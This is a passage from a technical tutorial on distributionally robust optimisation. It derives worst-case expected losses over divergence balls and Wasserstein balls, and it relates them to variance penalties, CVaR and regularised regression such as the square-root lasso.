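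Papers define χ² differently. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, use φ(t) = ½(t − 1)² and divide the budget by the sample size N. Their worst case is the mean plus √(2ρ·Var/N), and the budget of 0.12 here corresponds to ρ = 0.24 in their notation with N = 4.

**The formula is exact only while every weight is non-negative.** Duchi and Namkoong prove it without duality. Write each new weight as 1/N plus a change u. The gain in expected loss is the inner product of the changes with the centred losses, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality bounds that product by √(ρ·Var). The adversary attains the bound only if the changes are proportional to the centred losses. The smallest loss then has ratio 1 − (E[ℓ] − min ℓ)√(ρ/Var), which is non-negative only if

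ρ ≤ Var(ℓ)/(E[ℓ] − min ℓ)²

For losses 0, 0, 0 and 4, the limit on the budget is 3/1² = 3. At that budget, the worst case puts all the weight on the fourth example, and the ball contains every possible reweighting. For larger budgets, the formula's value keeps growing while the worst case stays at 4.

If the losses are reversed to 4, 4, 4 and 0, the variance is still 3, but the smallest loss is 3 below the mean, so the limit drops to 1/3. At ρ = 1 the formula gives 3 + √3 ≈ 4.73, but the true worst case is 4, the largest loss in the data.

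The formula can also be too high when ρ is too small for the adversary to put all the weight on the largest loss. With losses 0, 2, 2 and 4 and ρ = 1, the formula gives 2 + √2 ≈ 3.41. The best valid weights are 0, 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, which give a worst case of 3.33.

The full conjugate handles these cases. It can be written as (1 + t/2)₊² − 1, where x₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Substituting τ = η − 2λ in the dual and minimising over λ gives a formula that is exact at every budget:

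V(ρ) = inf over τ of τ + √(1 + ρ) · √(E[(ℓ − τ)₊²])

Examples with losses below τ get no weight, and the others get weight in proportion to ℓ − τ. In the original example with ρ = 0.12, τ is −4, which is below every loss, so every example keeps some weight. For losses 0, 2, 2 and 4 with ρ = 1, τ is 4/3, so the first example gets no weight. Melo derives a similar dual with one unknown for the Cressie-Read family of power-function divergences.

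Duchi and Namkoong also show that if the losses lie in an interval of length M, the variance formula overstates the worst case by at most Mρ in the units used here. The variance term shrinks only as √ρ, so the error is small by comparison when the budget is small. They also show that if the budget falls as 1/N and the loss has positive true variance, the formula is exact with a probability that approaches one exponentially fast in N.

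### A cap on the density ratio: conditional value-at-risk

Suppose the adversary may multiply the weight of any example by at most 1/α, where α is between 0 and 1, and faces no other limit. This is a φ-divergence with φ(s) = 0 for s between 0 and 1/α and infinity elsewhere. The conjugate is φ*(t) = t₊/α, so

λφ*((ℓ − η)/λ) = (ℓ − η)₊/α

and λ cancels. Any allowed reweighting costs nothing, and any other has an infinite cost, so the penalised form for every λ > 0 and the ball form for every ρ are the same:

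CVaR_α(ℓ) = inf over η of η + E[(ℓ − η)₊]/α

This is the conditional value-at-risk (also called average value-at-risk or expected shortfall), the average loss over the worst share α of the probability. The adversary gives the largest losses the maximum ratio of 1/α until the new probabilities sum to one, and gives the rest no weight. The optimal η is the loss at the cut-off. Some papers write the subscript as 1 − α.

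With α = 0.625, the largest allowed ratio is 1.6. The fourth example gets weight 0.4, and the first three share the remaining 0.6 in any way that keeps each at 0.4 or less. The worst-case expected loss is therefore 1.6, but the worst-case weights are not unique. The formula gives the same value at η = 0, where E[ℓ₊]/0.625 = 1.6.

A cap of 1/α on the ratio w is at least as strict as a KL ball of radius log(1/α). KL divergence is the average of log w under Q, so it can't exceed log(1/α) if w never exceeds 1/α. The entropic value-at-risk at that radius is therefore an upper bound on CVaR, sometimes a loose one. In the example, the radius is log 1.6 ≈ 0.47, and the worst case in that KL ball is about 2.85.

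### Total variation: the maximum plus a tail average

Total variation charges for moving probability, and the charge is m for moving a share m from some examples to others. The adversary's best destination is always the example with the largest loss, M. Moving a unit of probability there from an example with loss ℓ gains M − ℓ and costs λ, so the adversary moves all the probability from examples where M − ℓ exceeds λ and none from the rest. The dual confirms this:

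- penalised form: G(λ) = E[max(ℓ, M − λ)]
- ball form: V(ρ) = ρM + (1 − ρ)·CVaR_{1−ρ}(ℓ)

In the ball, the adversary moves a share ρ of the probability from the smallest losses to the largest. The remaining 1 − ρ has an average loss of CVaR_{1−ρ}. In the running example with ρ = 0.15, the adversary moves 0.15 from the zero losses, for instance 0.05 from each, to the fourth example. The worst case is 0.15 × 4 + 1 = 1.6.

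The penalty is hard to use here because the adversary moves nothing when λ is above 4 and everything when λ is below 4. At λ = 4, every radius from 0 to 0.75 is an implied radius. With more varied losses, the adversary moves examples one at a time as λ falls, but except at ties it still removes all of an example's weight or none of it.

These formulas use the divergence ball defined earlier, in which the adversary can only reweight the sample. For the unrestricted total variation ball, Kuhn and colleagues prove the same ball formula with M replaced by the largest loss at any possible input. If that largest loss were 10, the worst case at ρ = 0.15 would rise from 1.6 to 2.5. If the loss had no upper limit, the worst case would be infinite for every positive ρ.

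The next table lists the four adversaries, each with the budget that makes its worst case 1.6 for the original losses. The last column applies the same budget to the reversed losses, whose mean is 3.

| Uncertainty set | Budget | λ | Penalised value | Worst case, losses 4, 4, 4, 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KL | 0.054 | 5.77 | 1.288 | 3.53 |
| χ² | 0.12 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| Total variation | 0.15 | 4 | 1 | 3.6 |
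| Ratio cap | ratio at most 1.6 | any positive value | 1.6 | 4 |

Budgets that look equivalent on one set of losses can therefore differ on another. The ratio cap is most severe on the reversed losses because it restricts only increases in weight. The adversary can drop the one good example and raise the weight of each of the others by a third, which is well within the cap. Under KL, each further reduction of the good example's weight uses some of the budget.

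### Small balls and the variance

For a small budget, the choice among smooth divergences hardly matters. Suppose φ is smooth near 1 and φ′(1) = 0. The second condition costs nothing, because adding a multiple of s − 1 to φ leaves the divergence unchanged when the ratios average 1. *Worst-case sensitivity* (2020) starts from the expansion of the conjugate near zero:

φ*(t) = t + t²/(2φ″(1)) + smaller terms

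A small budget corresponds to a large λ, so (ℓ − η)/λ is small and we can substitute the expansion into the dual. As with χ², η is approximately the mean loss. The penalised value is then approximately E[ℓ] + Var(ℓ)/(2φ″(1)λ), and minimising over λ gives

V(ρ) ≈ E[ℓ] + √(2ρ·Var(ℓ)/φ″(1))

For χ², φ″(1) = 2, which gives the earlier formula. For KL, φ″(1) = 1, so the extra term is √(2ρ·Var). A KL budget therefore has about the same effect as a χ² budget twice as large. In the example, the matching budgets were 0.054 for KL and 0.12 for χ², a ratio of 2.2.

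The worst case rises with the square root of ρ because divergence is quadratic near P̂. Changing the weights by an amount ε raises the expected loss in proportion to ε but uses only about ε² of the budget. The curve V therefore has infinite slope at ρ = 0, so a small increase in the budget raises the worst case most when ρ is near zero.

Lam computes the next term for KL:

V(ρ) = E[ℓ] + √(2ρ·Var(ℓ)) + ρ·κ₃/(3·Var(ℓ)) + terms of order ρ^(3/2)

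Here κ₃ is the average cubed deviation from the mean, which is positive when a few losses are much larger than the rest. It is 6 for the original losses and −6 for the reversed ones. At ρ = 0.054, the first two terms give 1.57 for the original losses, and the third raises this to 1.606, compared with a true value of 1.6. For the reversed losses, the third term lowers 3.57 to 3.534, compared with a true value of 3.527. So at equal variance, a KL adversary raises the expected loss more when the losses have a long upper tail. χ² has no such correction as long as all weights are positive, and it raises the expected loss by 0.6 in both cases. For a linear loss under a Gaussian reference distribution, κ₃ and all later corrections are zero, which is why Hu and Hong's formula is exact.

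Lam mainly uses the expansion for a problem that the dual can't handle. In a queue, the waiting time of the hundredth customer depends on a hundred independent draws from the same uncertain distribution. The adversary's choice of that distribution therefore enters the objective a hundred times, and the problem is no longer convex. The expansion still holds, but a function g replaces the loss in the leading term. For each possible value of a draw, g adds the expected waiting time given that the first draw has that value, the expected waiting time given that the second does, and so on. Simulating the queue under the reference distribution is enough to estimate the variance of g.

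Duchi and colleagues prove the leading term for a general smooth φ when the budget shrinks in proportion to 1/N. A finite second moment of the loss is enough, and the examples may be dependent if they come from a stationary, ergodic process. For independent examples, the error is also small for all θ at once if the parameter set is compact and the loss doesn't change too fast with θ. With such a budget, the worst-case objective is therefore approximately the average training loss plus a small penalty on the standard deviation of the loss. Duchi and colleagues use this result to construct confidence intervals.

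The expansion doesn't apply to total variation or the ratio cap, because neither φ is smooth and strictly curved at 1. For both, the worst case initially rises in proportion to the change allowed, by an amount that doesn't depend on the variance. A small total variation budget adds ρ times the gap between the largest and smallest losses, and a cap of 1 + ε adds ε times the gap between the mean and the smallest loss.

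### Why not penalise the variance directly?

A small χ² ball gives the mean plus √(ρ·Var). Before Duchi and Namkoong, Maurer and Pontil proposed minimising this expression directly and proved statistical guarantees for doing so. However, the expression is generally not convex in θ, even if the loss is, so finding its minimum can be intractable.

The worst case over a divergence ball doesn't have this problem. It is convex whenever the loss is, because it is a maximum of weighted averages of the losses, with non-negative weights.

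By the Cauchy-Schwarz argument, the variance formula is also a maximum over weights that sum to one and satisfy the χ² limit, but these weights may be negative. This gives the adversary more choices, so the formula is an upper bound on the true worst case. Negative weights also explain the loss of convexity, since they turn convex losses into concave ones.

Negative weights can also improve a model's score when one of its losses rises. With ρ = 1, the variance formula gives 4.73 for a model with losses 4, 4, 4 and 0, but 4 for a model whose losses are all 4. Minimising the formula therefore selects the second model, which is worse on one example and better on none. The worst case over the χ² ball is 4 for both. More generally, when the weights are non-negative, raising one of a model's losses can never lower its worst case.

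Duchi and Namkoong give an example with a single parameter θ. The loss is |θ − X|, where X is equally likely to be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. The standard deviation of this loss has several local minima, rises to √2 at θ = ±2, and is constant beyond those points. It is therefore not convex, because a convex function on the whole line that is bounded above must be constant.

The duals show the same difference. Hu (2026), in *Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection*, writes the variance as the minimum over t of E[(ℓ − t)²], which makes it as easy to estimate from samples as an ordinary expected loss. For a portfolio, where the loss is linear in the amounts invested, the squared term is convex in those amounts and t together. For other convex losses it may not be, partly, Hu says, because the square is not monotone and falls as ℓ rises towards t. The χ² dual has (ℓ − τ)₊² in place of (ℓ − t)². This term never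 falls as the loss rises, so it is convex whenever the loss is, because a convex, non-decreasing function of a convex function is convex.

Every φ* has this property, because the density ratio can't be negative. When the loss is convex in θ, the general dual is therefore jointly convex in θ, λ and η, as Duchi and colleagues point out, and training becomes a single convex minimisation over all three. For many choices of φ and simple losses, this problem has a standard form that general-purpose convex solvers accept. For a neural network the objective is not convex, but for fixed λ and η it is still an average over training examples, so stochastic gradient training is possible.

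## What does a Wasserstein ball reduce to?

An adversary in a Wasserstein ball can move each training example's mass to any possible point, or spread it over many points. The unknown is therefore a distribution instead of N weights. Duality replaces it with a single number, the penalty weight λ, and a separate maximisation at each training example. For some losses, these maximisations become a finite convex program that standard solvers can handle.

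### Deriving the dual

Fix θ and write ℓ(z) for the loss. Under any coupling of P̂ with Q, the mass 1/N at example zᵢ ends up with some distribution Qᵢ, and Q is the average of Q₁, …, Q_N. Choosing Q together with a coupling therefore amounts to choosing these N distributions, and the adversary's problem becomes

maximise (1/N) Σᵢ E_{Qᵢ}[ℓ(z)] subject to (1/N) Σᵢ E_{Qᵢ}[c(z, zᵢ)] ≤ ρ

In a Wasserstein ball, only the starting distribution is fixed, so each example can be moved independently of the others, subject to a shared limit on transport cost. Finding the transport cost between two given distributions is a matching problem, because the moves have to fit both.

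In the penalised form, the adversary has no budget and instead maximises

(1/N) Σᵢ E_{Qᵢ}[ℓ(z) − λc(z, zᵢ)]

It can now choose each Qᵢ separately. The average of ℓ(z) − λc(z, zᵢ) under Qᵢ can't exceed the largest value of that expression, and the adversary achieves this value by sending all of the example's mass to a maximiser. (If no maximiser exists, it can get as close to the supremum as it likes.) The value is

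S_λ(zᵢ) = sup over z of ℓ(z) − λc(z, zᵢ)

Sinha and colleagues call this the robust surrogate loss, because it replaces the ordinary loss at zᵢ. It is never less than ℓ(zᵢ), since the penalty is zero when the example stays at zᵢ.

The penalised worst case G(λ) is therefore the average surrogate loss. The earlier concavity argument showed that V(ρ) is the infimum of λρ + G(λ) when V is finite and ρ > 0. Hence

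V(ρ) = inf over λ ≥ 0 of λρ + E_P̂[S_λ(z₀)]

This proof is complete for a finite sample. The dual for divergence balls needed a second multiplier, η, to make the probabilities sum to one. The Wasserstein dual doesn't need one, because moving mass doesn't change the total.

### The squared loss worked through

Let the loss be z² and the cost (z − z₀)², and let the data be 0 and √2, so that the mean loss is 1. For λ > 1, the expression z² − λ(z − z₀)² is concave in z. Setting its derivative to zero gives z = λz₀/(λ − 1), and substituting this back gives

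S_λ(z₀) = λz₀²/(λ − 1)

The average of z₀² is 1, so the average surrogate loss is λ/(λ − 1) for λ > 1. For λ ≤ 1, the surrogate loss at √2 is infinite, so the dual is the minimum of λρ + λ/(λ − 1) over λ > 1. This minimum is (1 + √ρ)², reached at λ = 1 + 1/√ρ. With ρ = 0.01, the best λ is 11.

| λ | Each point multiplied by | Transport cost spent | Average surrogate loss | Bound on the worst case at ρ = 0.01 |
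| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 1.2 | 0.04 | 1.2 | 1.26 |
| 11 | 1.1 | 0.01 | 1.1 | 1.21 |
| 21 | 1.05 | 0.0025 | 1.05 | 1.26 |

At λ = 11, the adversary multiplies each point by 1.1. The point at √2 moves to about 1.556, a squared distance of 0.02. Half of the mass is at that point, so the move uses exactly the budget of 0.01. The expected loss under the new distribution is 1.1² × 1 = 1.21, which equals the dual value.

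The adversary's budget limits squared distance, and it uses none of that budget on the point at 0. Moving that point by d raises its loss by d², which is one unit of loss per unit of squared distance. Moving the other point by d raises its loss by 2√2·d + d². Even at the end of that point's move, its loss is still rising at a rate of 11 units per unit of squared distance, which is the value of λ. A Wasserstein adversary therefore concentrates its budget on the examples where movement raises the loss most.

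### How general the formula is

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn proved the formula when the reference distribution is the training sample, the cost is a norm (so the order is 1), and the loss is a maximum of finitely many concave functions of z. They wrote the problem in terms of the N distributions Qᵢ, as above, and obtained the equality from existing duality theory for problems with moment constraints. Their assumptions made the finite convex program possible, but the duality holds much more widely.

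Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, allow any reference distribution on a Polish space. Polish spaces include Euclidean space and many spaces of random paths. The loss must have a finite mean under P̂ and be upper semicontinuous, which means that it may jump up at a point but not down. An error indicator has this property if points on the boundary count as errors. The cost must be lower semicontinuous, which means that it may jump down at a point but not up, and it must be positive for any move between different points. It needn't be symmetric or a power of a distance.

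Most of the extra work in their proof deals with reference distributions that aren't finite samples. The adversary then chooses a destination for each of infinitely many starting points, and the expected surrogate loss is defined only if S_λ is a measurable function of the starting point. Measurability isn't obvious when the cost can be discontinuous.

A motivating example is an insurer's risk of ruin. Brownian motion is a convenient approximation to the insurer's reserves, but real reserves may follow piecewise linear paths. A KL ball around Brownian motion excludes every process with such paths, because none has a density with respect to Brownian motion. A ball defined by transport cost can include them, and its dual requires only expectations under Brownian motion, which are often tractable or easy to simulate.

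A few days later, *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (Gao and Kleywegt, 2016) gave a similar result for costs equal to a distance raised to any power p ≥ 1. Blanchet and Murthy commented that its proof seemed to assume a locally compact space, which would rule out the spaces of paths in their own applications. Gao and Kleywegt's proof is distinctive because it constructs distributions in the ball whose expected losses approach the dual value, which also shows what a worst-case distribution looks like.

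### When the worst case is infinite

In the earlier example with the loss z² and p = 1, the worst case was infinite because the loss grew faster than the cost. Gao and Kleywegt compare these with a growth rate κ, the limit superior of (ℓ(z) − ℓ(z₀))/c(z, z₀) as z moves infinitely far from z₀. For the costs they use, which are powers of a distance, κ doesn't depend on z₀. If λ is below κ, the adversary can gain without limit by moving an example further away, so S_λ is infinite. Only values of λ at or above κ therefore matter in the dual. For the loss z² with squared-distance cost, κ = 1, which is why the worked example needed λ > 1.

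If κ is infinite, no penalty is large enough, and the worst case is infinite for every positive budget. Gao and Kleywegt therefore recommend choosing an order p large enough to make κ finite, and Blanchet and Murthy suggest using the same comparison to choose the cost function.

The dual formula can fail at ρ = 0. The ball then contains only P̂, so the worst case is the mean loss, but the dual value is infinite if κ is infinite.

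### The worst-case distribution

As λ increases, S_λ(zᵢ) falls at a rate equal to the transport cost of the adversary's move from zᵢ. The slope of the dual objective λρ + E_P̂[S_λ(z₀)] in λ is therefore ρ minus the average transport cost at that λ. At the best λ the slope is zero, so the adversary uses exactly the budget ρ, as in the worked example.

An example may have several maximisers at the best λ, at different distances. The objective then has a kink there, and the nearest maximisers determine its slope on the right and the furthest ones its slope on the left. Since the objective falls before the minimum and rises after it, the transport cost is at most ρ if every example moves to its nearest maximiser and at least ρ if every example moves to its furthest. Gao and Kleywegt mix these two plans so that the transport cost is exactly ρ. The mixture is in the ball and its expected loss equals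 the dual value, which proves the duality and shows that the mixture is a worst-case distribution. When exact maximisers don't exist, their proof uses near-maximisers.

Blanchet and Murthy use this to show that a transport plan within the budget is a worst case if and only if, for some λ, it moves mass from each starting point z₀ only to points z that maximise ℓ(z) − λc(z, z₀), and either it uses the whole budget or λ = 0. When λ = 0, the budget is large enough to move all the mass to points where the loss is highest. If each starting point has only one maximiser and a worst-case plan exists, that plan is unique.

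**Why one example may have to be split.** Take the earlier classifier with threshold t = 0 and a budget of ρ = 0.2, where the cost is the distance moved. Example A is 1 from the threshold, B is 0.2 from it and C is 2 from it. Count a point exactly on the threshold as an error. An example at distance d then has a surrogate loss of 1 − λd if that is positive, because the adversary moves it to the threshold, and 0 otherwise. The dual objective is

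0.2λ + (1/3)[(1 − λ)₊ + (1 − 0.2λ)₊ + (1 − 2λ)₊]

It is smallest at λ = 1, where it equals 0.467, the worst-case error rate found earlier. At this λ, the gain from moving B exceeds the penalty, and the gain from moving C falls short of it. For A, the gain and the penalty are both 1, so staying and moving are equally good. The adversary uses only 0.067 of transport if A stays and 0.4 if all of A moves. To use exactly 0.2, it moves 40% of A's mass to the threshold and leaves the rest in place.

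All of A stays when λ is just above 1 and moves when λ is just below 1, so the implied radius jumps from 0.067 to 0.4 as λ falls past 1. The penalised form gives a radius in between only at λ = 1, and only if the adversary moves the right fraction of A.

With N examples, the adversary never has to split more than one between two points. It can start with every example at its nearest maximiser and switch them to their furthest maximisers one at a time. The budget runs out during at most one of these switches, so only that example is split. Gao and Kleywegt conclude that if a finite sample has a worst-case distribution, it has one with at most N + 1 points.

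Because the split example carries a mass of only 1/N, Gao and Kleywegt can approximate the problem to any accuracy by classical robust optimisation in which the adversary chooses one destination for each point. Replacing each example with many identical copies of smaller weight increases the accuracy. The approximation is exact without any copies if the loss is concave in z, the transport cost is convex and the allowed points form a convex set, because the adversary can then send a split example to the weighted average of its two destinations without increasing the transport cost or lowering the expected loss.

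**The probability of an event.** If the reference distribution has a density, splitting usually isn't necessary. The adversary moves the points closest to the event into it until the budget runs out. Blanchet and Murthy show that the worst-case probability is the reference probability of an enlarged event, which includes every point that can reach the original event at a transport cost of at most 1/λ. Suppose P̂ is uniform between 0 and 1, the event is z ≥ 1 and the cost is distance. With a budget of 0.02, the best λ is 5 and the enlarged event is z ≥ 0.8. The adversary moves the top 20% of the mass by 0.1 on average, which raises the probability of the event from 0 to 0.2.

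**A worst-case distribution may not exist.** Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give an example in which all the data are at 0, the transport cost is distance, and the loss is z − 1 for z above 1 and 0 otherwise. Moving a small share m of the mass to z = ρ/m gives an expected loss of m(ρ/m − 1) = ρ − m, which approaches ρ as m shrinks. No distribution in the ball reaches ρ, because the loss is less than the distance from 0 at every point except 0 itself. The expected loss is therefore less than the expected distance, which is at most ρ, unless all the mass stays at 0, in which case the expected loss is 0.

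In this example κ = 1 and the best λ is also 1. At λ = 1 the only maximiser is 0, so the adversary has no optimal move that uses its budget. Worst-case distributions can still exist when the best λ equals κ. In the earlier example with loss 2z and a cost equal to distance, both are 2, but every point to the right of z₀ is a maximiser, so worst-case distributions exist at every budget. Gao and Kleywegt's analysis shows that if the best λ is above κ, the maximisers stay within a bounded region. In Euclidean space a worst-case distribution then exists.

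Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn prove that, for the losses they study, a worst-case distribution exists if the set of allowed points is closed and bounded or if the loss is concave. Images with pixel values between 0 and 1 form a closed and bounded set, so probability mass can't escape to infinity.

### When the dual is a finite convex program

The dual has only one unknown besides θ, but each evaluation requires N maximisations over z, and these can be hard. The case that Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn solve is a loss of the form

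ℓ(z) = max over k of ℓ_k(z), with K concave functions ℓ₁, …, ℓ_K

when the cost is a norm and the allowed points form a closed convex set. The surrogate loss at zᵢ is then the largest of K values, one for each piece:

sup over z of ℓ_k(z) − λ‖z − zᵢ‖

Each of these is a concave maximisation, so a local maximum is also a global one. What remains is to combine them with the minimisation over λ. The penalty λ‖z − zᵢ‖ is the largest value of the inner product ⟨v, z − zᵢ⟩ over vectors v whose dual norm ‖v‖* is at most λ. (The dual norm of v is its largest inner product with any vector of norm 1.) By the minimax theorem, the choice of v can come before the choice of z, and the dual becomes

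minimise λρ + (1/N) Σᵢ sᵢ over λ, sᵢ and vᵢₖ

subject to sup over z of [ℓ_k(z) − ⟨vᵢₖ, z − zᵢ⟩] ≤ sᵢ and ‖vᵢₖ‖* ≤ λ for every i and k

The remaining supremum is a convex conjugate, which has a known formula for many losses. The program has one vector vᵢₖ for each pair of an example and a piece, so its size grows with N × K. If the loss is also convex in θ, the program stays convex when θ is added as a variable, and a single minimisation trains the model.

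The condition on the loss covers several standard problems, including Scarf's newsvendor problem. There the seller loses money on unsold stock or on missed sales, so the loss is the larger of two linear functions of demand, and K = 2. For piecewise linear losses like this one, the program is linear if linear inequalities describe the allowed points and the cost is the 1-norm or the largest-coordinate norm. When every z is allowed, the program simplifies further to a norm penalty, which the next section covers.

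The probability that a system leaves a safe region is another case. If the region is a polytope, the system leaves it when it violates at least one of the linear inequalities that define it. The indicator of this event is the maximum of the constant 0 and, for each inequality, a function that equals 1 where the system violates that inequality and −∞ elsewhere. Each of these functions is concave.

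In a third case, a decision is followed by a correction, and the loss is the minimum value of the linear program that chooses the correction. If the uncertain quantities are the program's objective coefficients, the loss is concave in them and K = 1. If they are the requirements the correction must meet, the loss has one piece for each corner of the dual program's feasible set. The number of corners can grow exponentially with the size of the program, so the reformulation is finite but may be too large to solve.

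A companion program finds the worst-case distribution. Its unknowns are how much of each example's mass to assign to each piece of the loss and where to move that mass. The solution can have up to N × K points, although Gao and Kleywegt show that N + 1 are enough. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn suggest using these distributions to stress-test a proposed decision.

If the pieces aren't concave, the same finite program still gives an upper bound on the worst case, but the bound may not be exact. The squared loss needed no such program because the loss and cost are both quadratic, so the surrogate loss has a closed form. Neither method generally works for neural networks. Sinha and colleagues prove that computing the surrogate loss is NP-hard for networks with ReLU activations, the common choice that replaces negative values with zero. They train smooth networks instead, for which a large enough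 λ makes the maximisation concave.

### Keeping the labels fixed

The earlier classification example kept the labels fixed by making them infinitely costly to change. Without such a cost, the adversary might simply relabel correct examples as errors. For examples with an input x and a label y, Sinha and colleagues write the cost as

c((x, y), (x₀, y₀)) = c_x(x, x₀) if y = y₀, and infinity otherwise

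Any plan that moves a positive share of the mass to a different label then has an infinite expected cost. No finite budget allows such a plan, and under a penalty with λ > 0 its value is −∞. The surrogate loss becomes a maximisation over inputs alone:

S_λ(x₀, y₀) = sup over x of ℓ(θ; x, y₀) − λc_x(x, x₀)

Every distribution in the ball therefore has the same proportion of each label as the sample. The classes still share one budget, so the adversary may use all of it on examples of a single class.

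A finite label cost instead allows for some mislabelled data. In the classification example with t = 0 and ρ = 0.2, suppose that changing a label costs 0.5 per unit of mass. The adversary still moves B across the threshold, since that costs only 0.2 per unit. It then uses the remaining budget of 0.133 to change labels, because moving A would cost 1 per unit. This turns another 26.7% of the mass into errors. The worst-case error rate rises from 0.467 to 0.6.

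Infinite costs can also keep parts of the input fixed. Sinha and colleagues mention an adversary who can alter only a small region of an image, which corresponds to an infinite cost for changing any pixel outside that region.

Blanchet and Murthy's general theorem assumes a finite cost, and the theorem that Sinha and colleagues state assumes a continuous one, so neither covers the label cost as written. For a finite sample this doesn't matter, because the derivation at the start of this section also works with infinite costs, provided that 0 × ∞ counts as infinite when λ = 0. For general reference distributions, *Path-Space Model Risk via Signature-Induced Optimal Transport* (2026) extends Blanchet and Murthy's setting to costs that may be infinite. It also allows several transport costs, each with its own budget, so a designer could limit changes to inputs and labels separately, without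 expressing the cost of a wrong label as a distance between inputs.

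## When is a Wasserstein ball the same as a norm or gradient penalty?

For some losses, the maximisation at each example has a closed form. The worst case over a Wasserstein ball is then the average loss plus a penalty, so training does not require a search for damaging inputs. If the Wasserstein distance has order p = 1, the penalty depends on the steepest slope of the loss anywhere. For larger p, it depends on the slopes at the training examples. In linear models, both kinds of penalty involve a norm of the weights. For neural networks, the average loss plus the penalty is usually only a bound on the worst case or an approximation to it.

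### Order 1: the steepest slope

Suppose the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, so that |ℓ(z) − ℓ(z₀)| ≤ L‖z − z₀‖ for all z and z₀. The smallest such L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss. In a ball of order 1 the adversary moves the mass by at most r on average, so

V ≤ E_P̂[ℓ] + rL

The dual gives the same bound. At λ = L, moving a data point never raises the loss by more than the transport penalty, so the robust surrogate loss equals the ordinary loss and the dual objective is rL plus the average loss. The bound also holds for Wasserstein balls of every higher order, because they lie inside the first-order ball of the same radius r.

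Kuhn and colleagues show that the bound is exact if the loss is convex and the adversary can move mass to any point of the space. The slope of a convex function never decreases along a line, so the adversary can reach slopes close to L by going far enough in the right direction. It moves a share r/t of the mass a distance t in that direction, and as t grows, the increase in expected loss approaches rL.

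When the inputs are bounded, a convex loss doesn't guarantee that the worst-case increase equals the bound given by the steepest slope times the radius r. Let the loss be z², with all the data at 0 and inputs restricted to the interval from 0 to 1. The steepest slope is 2, so the bound is 2r. The largest possible increase is only r, reached by moving a share r of the mass to z = 1.

Even when the bound is exact, L may be hard to compute. Kuhn and colleagues note that computing it is NP-hard for some convex losses built from quadratics when distance is measured by the largest change in any coordinate.

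### Logistic regression with fixed labels

Let the label y be +1 or −1 and let the loss be log(1 + exp(−y⟨θ, x⟩)). The margin y⟨θ, x⟩ is positive when the model classifies the example correctly. Lowering the margin by one unit raises the loss by less than 1, but by nearly 1 if the example is badly misclassified. Moving x a distance t changes the margin by at most t‖θ‖*, where ‖θ‖* is the dual norm of the weights. The Lipschitz constant of the loss in x is therefore ‖θ‖*.

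With an infinite cost for changing labels, the adversary can still move each input in the direction that lowers its own margin. Far enough out, the slope in that direction approaches ‖θ‖* for both labels, so the bound is exact:

V = average loss + r‖θ‖*

If the distance between inputs is the largest change in any coordinate, the dual norm is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Penalising that sum tends to set some weights to exactly zero. If the distance is Euclidean, the dual norm is Euclidean too.

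For example, take r = 0.1, ‖θ‖* = 2 and a single example with margin 3. Its loss is 0.049, and the penalty of 0.2 raises this to 0.249. No distribution in the ball quite reaches that value. Moving 1% of the mass a distance of 10 lowers its margin to −17 and adds 0.17 to the expected loss. Moving 0.1% a distance of 100 adds 0.197.

The penalty would still be 0.2 if the margin were 30 or if there were a million examples. It depends only on the weights, because the adversary raises the loss by moving points far from the data. If the inputs are pixel values between 0 and 1, the adversary can't move them that far, and the formula is only an upper bound.

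### Order 2: squared error and the square-root lasso

As with the loss z² earlier, the worst case for squared error is infinite at every order below 2, unless the weights are all zero. At order 2 it has a closed form. Let eᵢ = yᵢ − ⟨θ, xᵢ⟩ be the residual of example i, and let MSE be the average of eᵢ². The labels are fixed and the transport cost is ‖x − xᵢ‖². Moving xᵢ a distance t in the worst direction raises the absolute residual by t‖θ‖*, so the surrogate loss is

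max over t ≥ 0 of (|eᵢ| + t‖θ‖*)² − λt²

The squared-loss example in the previous section is the case with weight norm 1, and the same steps work here. The surrogate loss is λeᵢ²/(λ − ‖θ‖*²) for λ > ‖θ‖*², the best penalty weight is λ = ‖θ‖*² + ‖θ‖*√MSE/r, and the worst case is

V = (√MSE + r‖θ‖*)²

With MSE 1, weight norm 2 and r = 0.1, the best λ is 4 + 20 = 24 and the worst case is 1.2² = 1.44. The dual objective gives the same value, because λr² is 0.24 and the average surrogate loss is 1.2. At this λ the adversary moves each input by 0.1|eᵢ|, which enlarges every residual by a fifth and uses the full budget of r² = 0.01.

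Minimising V over θ is the same as minimising its square root, √MSE + r‖θ‖*. If the distance is the largest change in any coordinate, this becomes

√MSE + r × (sum of the absolute weights)

which is the square-root lasso, a standard method for regression with many inputs. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, credit Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2019) with this equivalence, and also with linking Wasserstein balls to penalised logistic regression.

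The ordinary lasso adds the same sum of absolute weights to MSE itself. A good penalty weight for it depends on the variance of the noise, which is usually unknown. Belloni, Chernozhukov and Wang proposed the square-root lasso in 2011 to avoid this. Expanding V shows why it helps:

V = MSE + 2r‖θ‖*√MSE + r²‖θ‖*²

The middle term multiplies the weight norm by the typical size of a residual, so noisier data increase the penalty even when r stays the same.

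### Between order 2 and pointwise perturbation

For squared error, the objective of pointwise adversarial training is the average of (|eᵢ| + r‖θ‖*)², or

MSE + 2r‖θ‖* × (mean absolute residual) + r²‖θ‖*²

The pointwise objective differs from the order-2 objective only in using the mean absolute residual instead of √MSE. The two objectives are equal if all residuals have the same absolute value, and otherwise the pointwise objective is smaller.

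Stefansson and colleagues show that both are cases of one formula. For every order p from 2 to infinity, the worst case is

max of (1/N) Σᵢ (|eᵢ| + tᵢ‖θ‖*)² over tᵢ ≥ 0 whose average p-th power is at most rᵖ

Each example has its own perturbation size tᵢ, and p determines how unequal these sizes can be. Earlier work showed that this expression is a lower bound. The bound is exact because the squared residual is concave in squared distance, so the adversary never gains by splitting an example.

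The table gives the worst case for two examples with residuals 0 and √2, again with MSE 1, weight norm 2 and r = 0.1.

| Order p | Move, residual 0 | Move, residual √2 | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0 | 0.141 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.118 | 1.367 |
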